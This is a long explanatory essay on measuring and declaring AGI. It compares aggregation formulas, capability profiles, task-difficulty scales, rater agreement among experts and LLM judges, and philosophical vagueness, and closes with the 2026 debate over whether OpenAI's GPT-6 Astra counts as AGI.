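The last row shows an oddity of the geometric mean. A zero in any domain makes the overall score zero, yet a score of only 30 in the weak domain brings the system level with the all-rounder.

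Fourati argues that averages flatter today's AI. In people, poor working memory holds back reasoning and learning, and in engineering the weakest part often limits the whole machine. Hendrycks and colleagues half agree, since they warn that a system with a 90% score and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. Fourati's solution is to avoid choosing a single rule and to combine a whole family of them, the generalised means:

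M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

M(p) is the ordinary average when p is 1, and low results count for more as p falls. It is the geometric mean at 0 and the harmonic mean at −1, and it approaches the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. Fourati's coherence score is the average value of M(p) as p goes from −1 to 1. A system with equal results everywhere has the same M(p) for every p, so its coherence score equals its ordinary average.

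GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24% on this measure and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (Fourati starts GPT-5 one point higher than the published total.) The geometric mean on its own is 16% for GPT-5. Fourati replaces each zero score with a millionth of full marks, because otherwise GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make the whole mean zero.

Replacing that constant with a floor of 1% of full marks would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39% and its coherence score to about 36%. A zero in the original table means only that GPT-5 passed none of the tests for that domain, so it may still have some of the ability. Nobody knows whether a millionth or a hundredth is closer to the truth, but the choice changes the final score by about 12 points.

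The result also depends on where one applies the rule. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech and two-thirds for its voice, but nothing for rhythm, musical judgement or hearing the separate sounds in words. Its average for auditory processing was 60%. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean within the domain would bring this close to zero because of the abilities that scored nothing, despite the full marks for transcription.

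As evidence for the measure, Fourati cites ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles in the ARC series, on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-5's 24% is closer to those scores than its 58% average is. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things, and scores on easier puzzles would have been closer to the average.

Strict scoring rules can also misjudge people. A historian blind from birth would get little or nothing for visual processing, which would bring her geometric mean close to zero, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. But a system that forgets everything overnight would be hopeless at running a project alone, however well it did elsewhere. How much a weakness matters depends on the work and on whether a person can cover for it. Fourati accepts that no single number captures general intelligence and suggests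 publishing the average next to the coherence score.

A panel that judges holistically has to answer the same question. A member who says that nothing without memory can be AGI is using something close to the minimum, and one who says "it's mostly there" is averaging. A formula has the advantage that members must state which method they are using.

### A profile without a total

DeepMind's framework of March 2026 avoids the problem by not calculating a total score. Its ten faculties are perception, generation (producing text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. The list has no separate faculty for mathematics or for reading and writing, which together supplied 20 of GPT-5's 57 points, so GPT-5 could look rather different under this framework.

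*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes a three-step test. First, evaluators give the system a range of tasks for each faculty, some easy for people and some hard. The questions should be private so that no model has trained on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Second, a large, representative sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. Third, the evaluators calculate the percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty and plot the ten results side by side.

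A percentile compares the system with people, which the AGI Score does not. "Better than 70% of adults at social cognition" is also easier for a minister to understand than 7 points out of 10. But a percentile shows only how many people the system beats, not by how much. Once a system has beaten everyone in the sample, further improvement doesn't change its percentile.

The DeepMind researchers describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one in 11 would be. The researchers also write that a system lagging behind humans on one or more faculties clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence.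 If lagging means being below the median, most people would fail this standard too. Requiring a system to be at the median on every faculty is more demanding than it sounds, because only an unusually well-rounded person would qualify.

The framework doesn't set a threshold for AGI. Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on nine faculties and the 30th on social cognition. DeepMind would say that it has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle with some real work, but readers would have to decide for themselves whether it is an AGI.

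Before anyone reads the profile, evaluators have to combine many tasks into one result per faculty. They can use simple aggregation or a statistical model that estimates ability from the pattern of answers, and DeepMind doesn't choose between them. The profile therefore contains ten totals, one per faculty, even though it has no overall total. Evaluators also have to decide how to treat tools. DeepMind wants to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and accepts any method of remembering. Yet a system that looks up a historical date shows that it can search, but not that it knows history. The researchers call such issues "thorny" and leave them to be settled separately for each test. A model that keeps good notes might do well on memory under DeepMind's approach and still score zero from Hendrycks and colleagues.

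The framework is also mostly a plan. The profiles DeepMind published describe three hypothetical systems, and its researchers say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When DeepMind announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it launched a competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, to build tests that fill these gaps. Even once all the tests exist, its researchers would need evidence that the ten faculties predict how well a system does real work. They advise anyone deploying a system to test it on the job itself as well.

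### Rating the tasks instead of the system

Zhou and colleagues started with words, writing scales that describe how demanding a task is. They then used the scales to give thousands of test questions numerical ratings, and worked out each system's abilities from the questions it got right. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, but the figures here come from the March 2025 version.

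Of the 18 scales, eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and identifying relevant information, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", and every level has a description and three examples. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for working with quantities.

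GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, they kept only questions where no other demand was rated higher than the one for natural science. They plotted the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fitted a smooth curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3.

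Unlike an ordinary score, this figure shouldn't change much when the mix of questions changes. Llama got 62% of the natural-science questions right. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, Llama's score would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, so its ability would still be 4.3. A minister could therefore compare two models that had taken different tests, provided the question ratings were sound.

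Five people independently rated a sample of questions, and their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index for which 0.7 usually counts as good. They then settled on consensus ratings, whose agreement with GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86. However, the paper describes this second figure as a value of the same index in one place and as a rank correlation in another. A rank correlation can be high even if GPT-4o rates every question one level too hard, which would inflate every model's estimated ability by one level.

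A better defence of the method is that its ratings can be used to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to do this. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% on types of task that it had not seen in training and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks, but scored only 79% on new types of task and 69% on new benchmarks. Its training also took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model assessed, compared with four seconds on a laptop for the simple program.

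Predictions were weakest for strong models on new kinds of tasks, where they would now be most useful. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the figure fell from 85% on familiar tasks to 71% on new benchmarks. The researchers think one reason is a shortage of very hard questions. Anyone can extend the worded scales by describing a level 7, but there are too few questions that hard, and the shortage matters more now that models are far stronger than o1. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10, but someone would have to write them and provide example questions at each level.

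The approach is promising for the small firm with its unsorted receipts. The firm could rate its own work on the scales and might find that sorting the receipts needs only level 1 in quantities but level 4 in identifying relevant information. A model with an ability of 4.5 in quantities but 3 in identifying relevant information would probably fail, and the firm would know why, which it couldn't learn from an average over all 18 abilities.

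The firm would have to interpret the ability scores carefully, because an ability of 4 means that the model fails half the tasks at level 4. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a bookkeeper. Suppose that each step down the scale triples the odds of success. The model then gets 75% right at level 3, 90% at level 2, and just under 99% at level 0. Zhou and colleagues took the 50% mark from the tradition of human testing, and although it is sensible for comparing models, it is a poor basis for deciding whether to rely on them.

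The choice of scales was also a judgement. The *ADELE technical blog* says the team defined the abilities in advance instead of discovering them in the data. The scales' accurate predictions are good evidence that people and GPT-4o can put the difficulty of a task into words, but much weaker evidence that intelligence has 18 parts, or ten. Just six of the team's measures predict almost as well as the full set, and some of the 18 scales are closely correlated.

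## How far raters agree

The five people who rated questions for Zhou and colleagues agreed closely, but they judged one question at a time, with a description and three examples for every level. A panel deciding whether a system "matches a skilled adult at most cognitive tasks" would have far more evidence to weigh and much less guidance. If a different panel would have reached the opposite verdict, a minister who acts on the first panel's verdict is relying partly on who was chosen for that panel.

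### What 75% agreement is worth

Suppose two reviewers look at the same 100 pieces of work by an AI system and pass or fail each one.

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 70 | 12 |
| First reviewer fails | 13 | 5 |

The two reviewers agree on 75 of the 100 pieces, only slightly more than we would expect by chance. The first reviewer passes 82 pieces and the second passes 83. If they had assigned those passes at random, they would both have passed about 68% of the work (0.82 × 0.83) and both failed about 3% (0.18 × 0.17), for a total agreement of about 71%.

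The psychologist Jacob Cohen published a correction for this in 1960. His kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters actually achieved:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two reviewers it is (0.750 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711), or about 0.13. It is so low because, as the table shows, at least one reviewer failed 30 of the pieces, but both failed only five of those.

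Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the reviewers had still agreed on 75 pieces but each had passed about half of the work, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.50. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that very uneven verdicts can lower kappa even when raters usually agree, so it also reports raw agreement. A kappa of 0.13 therefore means that these 100 pieces provide little evidence that the reviewers can agree on which work is bad, but it doesn't prove that they were careless.

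For more than two raters, or for ordered levels, the usual statistic is Krippendorff's alpha, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, explain. It compares the observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

On an ordinal scale, alpha counts ratings of 2 and 3 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 2 and 5, so it suits scales such as DeepMind's and the OECD's. Both statistics need many cases, so neither can measure the reliability of a panel that gives one verdict on one system.

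### Eleven experts and a test for adults

In 2021, before it developed its AI Capability Indicators, the OECD ran the closest thing yet to a test of this kind of panel. It asked 11 computer scientists whether AI could answer the 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions in its Survey of Adult Skills, which measures how well adults handle everyday texts and numbers.

Without running any systems, the experts rated each question from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100% ("Yes, AI can do it"), or answered "Don't know". They were to imagine a team with $1 million and a year to adapt existing techniques to the test. According to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, the experts had two weeks to complete the ratings online. They then saw their own ratings next to the group's average and discussed the disputed questions for four hours. They could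 change their answers afterwards, but none of them did.

The experts gave these ratings a year before ChatGPT came out, so their conclusions about AI are out of date, but the pattern of disagreement is still useful. On literacy questions, an average of 78% of the experts who gave a definite answer agreed with the majority. On numeracy questions, for which the OECD later added four specialists, the average was only 62%. The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* acknowledges that the results may be arbitrary, because a single vote often decided whether AI counted as able to answer a question.

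Even 62% overstates how much the numeracy panel agreed. About 13 of the 15 experts gave a definite answer to a typical question. If 13 people voted by tossing coins, the larger side would average about 61% of the votes.

In the OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, five experts gave AI average numeracy ratings of 20% or less and four gave it 80% or more, so they weren't guessing. Two-thirds of the experts with a definite view agreed on 48 of the 57 literacy questions but only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions.

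The experts disagreed mainly because they had different systems in mind. One question shows a salesperson's travel log and asks how much her employer owes her for the last trip. Anyone can work it out by multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a daily allowance. Some experts imagined a program trained on many similar tables and gave a high rating. Others imagined one system that could handle the whole test, including its maps, charts and photographs, and gave a low one. In discussion, both groups found they agreed that developers could build a set of narrow tools that would pass the test, but that nobody could yet build a system with general mathematical ability.

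One expert, Vasile Rus, disagreed with his own earlier ratings. His average rating of AI's numeracy fell from 70% in a 2016 pilot to 2% in the later exercise because he now pictured a more general system, according to the OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*. The panel's overall numeracy estimate fell by 14 percentage points between the two exercises, although nobody thought AI had got worse at arithmetic. The estimate rose among the six experts who took part both times.

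The OECD tried to fix the problem by giving the four specialists nine example questions and a fuller account of the skills involved, and by asking each of them to describe a single system that would take the whole test. They found the task clear but still gave very different ratings, this time because they treated the imaginary year of preparation differently. Three thought the field was moving so fast that AI would probably be able to pass within the year. The fourth rated the techniques as they stood, although he too expected AI to be able to pass within a year.

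Baret, Révai and colleagues, who reviewed this exercise and several similar ones, report that agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was generally low. The experts could usually agree on a description of what AI could do, but their ratings did not match. The OECD then shifted its effort toward benchmarks and other direct measures, which became part of the evidence for its later indicators.

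An AGI panel would have one advantage, because it could try the system instead of imagining it. If the experts had watched a real system fill in the expense claim, they would have had little to argue about on that question. But a demonstration can't settle whether a model with a dozen specialised tools counts as one general system. A verdict on AGI depends almost entirely on that question, so the OECD's result is a serious warning.

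### Judging finished work

Raters find it easier to compare two finished pieces of work. In OpenAI's *GDPval* study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared AI systems' work with an expert's on tasks from 44 occupations. The graders saw the request and the files but not who had produced each answer, and a comparison took them over an hour on average.

For each comparison, a grader's verdict counts as 1 for preferring the AI's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their verdicts, so a tie against a preference counts as 0.5. Agreement averaged 70.8% between pairs of human graders and 65.7% between human graders and an automated grader based on GPT-5.

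These figures are not corrected for chance. If graders never called a tie and preferred each side half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. The corrected figures would then be about 0.42 between people and 0.31 between people and the automated grader. These are rough estimates, since real graders do call ties. Patwardhan and colleagues say they left out kappa and alpha because the verdicts are ordinal, but alpha has a version for ordinal data.

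Moderate agreement is good enough for GDPval's purpose. For the main results, OpenAI collected nine comparisons for each model on each of 220 tasks, so one grader's unusual preferences hardly affect the total. A one-off verdict on AGI isn't averaged over many comparisons, so one grader's preferences could affect it much more.

Agreement was also highest for the weaker models, because graders could more easily tell their work from an expert's. Raters will therefore probably disagree most when a system is close to the human standard, which is when people need a verdict on AGI. The best model in this 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1, already matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

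The graders may sometimes have guessed which work came from a machine, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. On a question as contentious as AGI, raters who recognise a system may find it hard to ignore their existing opinions of it.

### Language models as judges

Paying a professional for an hour per comparison is expensive, so developers increasingly use language models as judges. Norman and colleagues tested 21 such models across about 541,000 judgments. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88 on a benchmark whose questions have objectively correct answers, but only 0.49 on MT-Bench, where the judge predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Judging AGI is probably more like the second task, because people disagree about what a good answer would be.

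Chance agreement explains only part of the gap between a judge's "85% agreement" on MT-Bench and its kappa of only about 0.48. Norman and colleagues, who point out the gap, attribute it to chance, but they take chance agreement to be about one-third, and at that rate 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the 85% excludes cases that people called ties. Comparing two agreement figures therefore requires checking which cases each one includes.

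A model can also be very consistent and still be a poor judge. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time it repeated the test (a reliability of 0.99), but it favoured replies in one position about 69% of the time. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have favoured each position 50% of the time. Several larger models had almost no such bias.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found more encouraging results when it compared model judges with five human experts on 135 examples. Each judge scored one defined feature of a submission, such as its validity. The judges agreed with the experts' combined view (kappa 0.77 to 0.84) about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

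However, the choice of experts can change the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a model judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study for thinking about AGI. It had three trained examiners and 26 language models mark the same 15 essay answers from Thai law exams, all using the official marking rules and a reference answer. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models, so the models looked like much better markers.

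On ten of the answers, though, people and models did equally well, with an alpha of 0.75. The difference came entirely from the five answers to one question. Some candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decided the case, and the rules don't specify how to mark such answers. Two examiners gave them 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. The examiners' alpha on this question was −0.34, which is worse than chance.

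Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the strict examiner's reading. A panel of models alone would have agreed fairly well, which would have hidden the gap in the rules. The study is small, but it gives good reason not to treat 26 models as 26 independent opinions. If a definition of AGI doesn't specify whether a system must learn from experience, model judges might all assume the same answer, and a reader would mistake their agreement for evidence.

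GDPval's automated grader agreed less with people when it assessed work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. A developer's model is therefore a poor choice for assessing that developer's claim to have built AGI.

### Essays, papers and patients

In 1961, Paul Diederich and two colleagues at the Educational Testing Service had 53 readers from several professions sort 300 student essays into nine grades without any agreed criteria. About 94% of the essays received at least seven different grades, and the typical correlation between two readers was 0.31. People who give holistic verdicts on AGI, such as Mollick's "almost", work under similar conditions, since each rater decides what matters.

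Rubrics, which spell out what each mark requires, improve on this. Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies in 2007 and concluded that rubrics can make marking more reliable, especially when markers also have examples and training. But rubrics do not eliminate disagreement. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite research on high-stakes exams in which even trained markers did not converge on a single true score.

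Exam boards mark thousands of answers to the same question, so they can pick sample scripts for every grade and check new markers against them. AGI panels can't check their raters this way because there is no agreed example of an AI system that only just qualified as AGI.

Peer review is a closer comparison, because reviewers judge new work with no answer key and have to balance several qualities. In 2014, the organisers of the AI conference NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They made the same decision on roughly 74% of the papers, but both rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance, and kappa was only about 0.3. A repeat in 2021, with about five times as many papers, found similar results. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run the 2014 experiment, later estimated that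 about half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective.

An AGI panel might agree more often than conference reviewers do. Conferences have limited space, so committees must choose between papers of almost equal merit, and reviewers have many papers to read. A panel could spend months on one system. But more time wouldn't settle disagreements about how to weigh one trait against another, such as originality against soundness in a paper, or scientific talent against a poor memory in an AI system.

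Research on prediction bears on how a panel should combine its evidence. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of forecasting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would break parole or how well a student would do. In one, a professional weighed all the information and gave an overall judgement. In the other, a clerk put the information into a fixed formula. The formula did as well or better in nearly all of the roughly 20 studies he found. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and professionals in only 6% to 16%. The professionals did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews, which is a reason for concern about judging a model mainly by talking to it.

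Formulas have an advantage partly because they are consistent, and this should also hold when judging progress toward AGI. A panel of experts could judge each ability and then combine the verdicts using a rule published beforehand.

The evidence on accuracy applies much less well to judging AGI. Meehl could check each forecast, because the prisoner either broke parole or didn't. No later event will show whether a system really was AGI in October 2026, so nobody can use past cases to find the right weights or prove that a formula beats a panel. The research is a better guide to questions with checkable answers, such as whether a system will keep a firm's books for a year without a serious error.

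Meehl also saw that a formula sometimes needs overruling. His example was a man who has just broken his leg when a formula predicts that he will go to the cinema tonight. The equivalent for an AI system might be finding out that it had seen the answers to half of its tests. A panel should be able to set the rule aside for such a reason, as long as it records the reason in writing. If it makes an exception every time it dislikes the result, it has returned to holistic judgement.

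### What can reduce disagreement

Anchor examples show raters what a level looks like in practice. No system is agreed to be AGI, so the best substitute anchor is human work. METR's maintainers reviewed human-written patches alongside the AI's. An AGI panel could similarly judge a month of work by ordinary skilled adults alongside the AI's, without knowing which work came from the AI.

Invented cases could help too. DeepMind has published capability profiles of three hypothetical systems, and someone could easily write 30 more. Two panels could judge all of them independently before either looked at the real system, which would provide enough cases to calculate kappa or alpha. If the panels disagreed about the invented systems, neither panel's verdict on the real system would deserve much trust.

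Training makes raters agree more, but it can do so by teaching them all the same answer to a disputed question. Akarajaradwong and colleagues deliberately gave their examiners no practice round, because it would have erased the differences they wanted to study. An exam board has the authority to tell its markers how to treat a missing citation, but it is much less clear who has the authority to tell an AGI panel whether "most" means 51% or 90%. Whoever decides this is completing the definition, and should publish the decision with the training material.

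In pairwise comparison, raters only have to say which of two pieces of work is better, so they don't need to remember where the boundary between two levels lies. But a ranking has no pass mark. Raters might all agree that Astra is more capable than GPT-5 and still disagree about whether either is an AGI. GDPval deals with this by always comparing against a human expert's work. This gives the result a fixed meaning for that task, but someone must still choose the tasks and the experts.

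Raters should also give their verdicts independently before they discuss them. Otherwise a confident or senior member may sway the rest, and the panel will seem more united than it was. The OECD used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts rate alone, see a summary of the group's answers and rate again, until they reach a consensus. Baret and colleagues say that the OECD's experts often explained in the meeting how they would change their ratings, but rating so many questions had taken a long time and they did not go back to the survey to rate again. A panel could avoid this by voting again before the meeting ends, only on the points in dispute. It should publish both sets of votes, so that readers can see how much the discussion changed the verdicts.

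The last remedy is to average several raters. If their errors are independent, some will be too generous and others too strict, and the errors will partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater, which we can estimate from the correlation between two raters, and k is the number of raters. Four raters with a reliability of 0.5 each have a combined reliability of (4 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. Nine would reach 0.9. Even Diederich's readers, with a reliability of 0.31 each, would reach 0.8 in groups of nine.

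Recruiting so many experts is difficult. The OECD contacted 170 experienced researchers for a larger survey about AI and a school science test, and only 18 completed it. Some of them were offered an €800 fee. However, Baret and colleagues found that a small group gave much the same overall results as a larger one, so a panel may not need dozens of members.

But the formula assumes that all the raters are answering the same question. Suppose 11 experts rate AI's numeracy. Six picture a set of narrow tools and give a rating of 90%, and five picture one general system and give a rating of 10%. The average is 54%. If someone who pictures the general system replaces one of the six, the average falls to 46% and the majority changes from "yes" to "no", even though AI hasn't changed.

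Adding experts to the panel would make the average more precise without correcting it. If 1,000 experts were divided equally between the two readings, the average would be 50%, and another 1,000 divided the same way would give almost the same figure. A reader would think that AI could do about half of the test, which none of the experts believes. The OECD noticed this in its own data, where some averages were close to 50% because experts disagreed, not because they rated AI's ability as medium.

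When raters have understood a question in two ways, it is better to ask it once for each meaning. Baret and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that researchers report two or three estimates if the experts belong to distinct schools of thought. In 2021, the OECD's computer scientists could probably have given two fairly clear answers about the numeracy test, yes for a collection of narrow tools and no for a single general system.

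## Where the boundary of AGI lies, and why it stays vague

Asking a separate question for each meaning would have given the OECD clearer answers, but it would not have ended every disagreement. Suppose all the experts picture one general system, agree that it must answer "most" numeracy questions, and find that it answers 60% of them. They could still disagree about whether 60% counts as "most".

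Their disagreement would come from vagueness, which means that a word has no sharp boundary. The traditional example is a heap of sand. If someone removes one grain at a time, the heap eventually stops being a heap, but no single grain seems to make the difference. Counting the grains doesn't help, because someone who knows the number still has to decide whether that many make a heap.

Ambiguity differs from vagueness in that an ambiguous word has several meanings. "AGI" is ambiguous when one person uses it to mean a system that outperforms people at most paid work and another uses it to mean one that learns new skills efficiently. They may agree about everything a particular system can do and still argue about whether it is AGI, and they can often end the argument by saying which meaning they intend.

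Some arguments continue even then. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described art and democracy as "essentially contested concepts". Calling a country a democracy is partly praise, so people who care most about elections and people who care most about equality both want the word for what they value. Both sides know they use the word differently, but neither will give it up.

Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that AGI fits this description fairly well, because calling something intelligent evaluates it as well as describing it. For example, Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors argued in *Nature* that the overall evidence already justifies calling today's AI generally intelligent. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that such claims confuse high benchmark results with flexibility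 in the real world, which they consider central to general intelligence. Another benchmark result is unlikely to settle this disagreement.

Gallie thought that arguments over essentially contested concepts could go on forever, but arguments over AGI probably would not. If a system outdid every living person at every mental task, few people would still refuse to call it AGI. Values matter most in deciding what counts as AGI while systems are far better than people at some things and far worse at others.

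Better data and a stipulated definition, in which someone announces what a word will mean for a particular purpose, solve different problems:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Does better data settle it? | Does a stipulated definition settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Nobody has tested whether the system can run a month-long project | Yes | No |
| Vagueness | The system does 70% of tasks well, and the standard says "most" | No | Yes, by drawing a line that could have gone elsewhere |
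| Ambiguity | One person means paid work and another means learning new skills | No | Yes, by choosing one meaning |
| Contested values | People disagree about which abilities deserve the name | No | Only for people who accept the definition |

### Borderline cases

Supervaluationism, which the philosopher Kit Fine developed in a 1975 paper, is a way of reasoning about vague words. It considers every precise definition of a word that fits how people use it. A system is determinately AGI if it qualifies under all of these definitions, determinately not AGI if it qualifies under none, and a borderline case otherwise.

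Suppose AGI means matching the median skilled adult on "most" cognitive tasks, and any threshold from 51% to 90% is a reasonable reading of "most". If s is the share of tasks on which a system succeeds, then:

- s ≥ 90%: determinately AGI
- s < 51%: determinately not AGI
- 51% ≤ s < 90%: borderline

A system that succeeds on 70% of tasks is borderline, because it qualifies if the threshold is 60% but not if it is 80%. Further testing might show that the true figure is 68% or 73%, but the system would still be borderline.

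The choice of comparison group can also make a system borderline. Suppose a system succeeds on 92% of tasks when testers compare it with everyone who has the relevant skill, but on only 65% when they compare it with professionals. It passes every threshold in the range against the wider group, but only those up to 65% against professionals. If both groups are reasonable choices, the system is borderline, and it would become a clear case by reaching 90% against professionals. Testers can therefore measure how far a system is from the edge of the grey area, but they can't use those measurements to decide where to draw a line inside it.

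Some conclusions hold wherever the boundary of AGI is drawn. If system B can do everything that system A can, and more, then B meets every threshold that A meets. A panel can therefore conclude that if A is AGI, so is B, before deciding whether either is.

Oddly, supervaluationists have to accept that "there is an exact percentage at which AGI begins" is true, because every sharp definition includes one, even though they deny that any particular percentage is the right one. The philosopher Timothy Williamson instead holds that vague words have sharp boundaries but that we can't know where they are. Neither theory would give a minister a specific percentage to use.

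A more practical difficulty is deciding which definitions are admissible. Someone might reject 51% as too low for "most cognitive tasks" or want to include 95%, so the edges of the grey area are also vague. People with different values also disagree about which definitions to consider, as they did over Astra.

### The argument over Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the briefing in which Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

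Brockman was more definite in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery. The AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, he wrote a few days later that the world was entering the AGI era, whether people credited this model, the last one or the next one. It is sensible to describe a vague boundary as an era with no definite first model, just as we can call someone middle-aged without naming the day it happened. But no test could show that Brockman was wrong, so his remark gives the minister little to act on.

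On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he had announced AGI before and had recently called the term effectively meaningless. His post also promoted the Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used to develop Astra. Huang's commercial interest doesn't make his claim false. The bigger problem was that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Gary Marcus complained.

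The people who denied that Astra was AGI didn't share a definition either. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, used a very demanding standard. He said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and he predicted that an eight-year-old could do trivial things that it couldn't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney instead held OpenAI to the definition in its own charter. Brockman could be right that a blurry era has begun even if Walsh's prediction is correct.

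OpenAI's charter definition at least shows which evidence to look for, since it requires a system to be highly autonomous and to outperform people in most valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* finds that Astra comes closer to the autonomy requirement than any earlier OpenAI model. Astra completed 72.6% of the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7% and took 75 minutes per task.

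The evidence that Astra can do most economically valuable work is much weaker. Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic professional tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step business processes. On Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, Astra ranked well below Sol, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. None of these tests covers most of the economy, but they don't support the claim that Astra already meets OpenAI's definition.

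The AGI Society checked Astra against a much longer list of proposed tests on 10 September. Its review separates direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable evidence, as Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains.

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case of a test that Astra took and did very well on, at least with the harness that kept its reasoning. The AGI Society had to rely on earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace Test, in which a system must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. It is reasonable to expect a newer model to match its predecessors at conversation, but that is an inference, and Astra's ranking on GDPval shows that a new model can be worse at some things.

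Nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence. Researchers have also proposed the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but a language model can't take it without a robot. Astra came closest to outright failure on the ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed. Marcus thought it met only one or two of them.

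The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with another model's work. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped formalise and check it. Crediting Astra with the discovery means judging OpenAI's systems together, as the OECD did when it judged creativity by one system and language by another.

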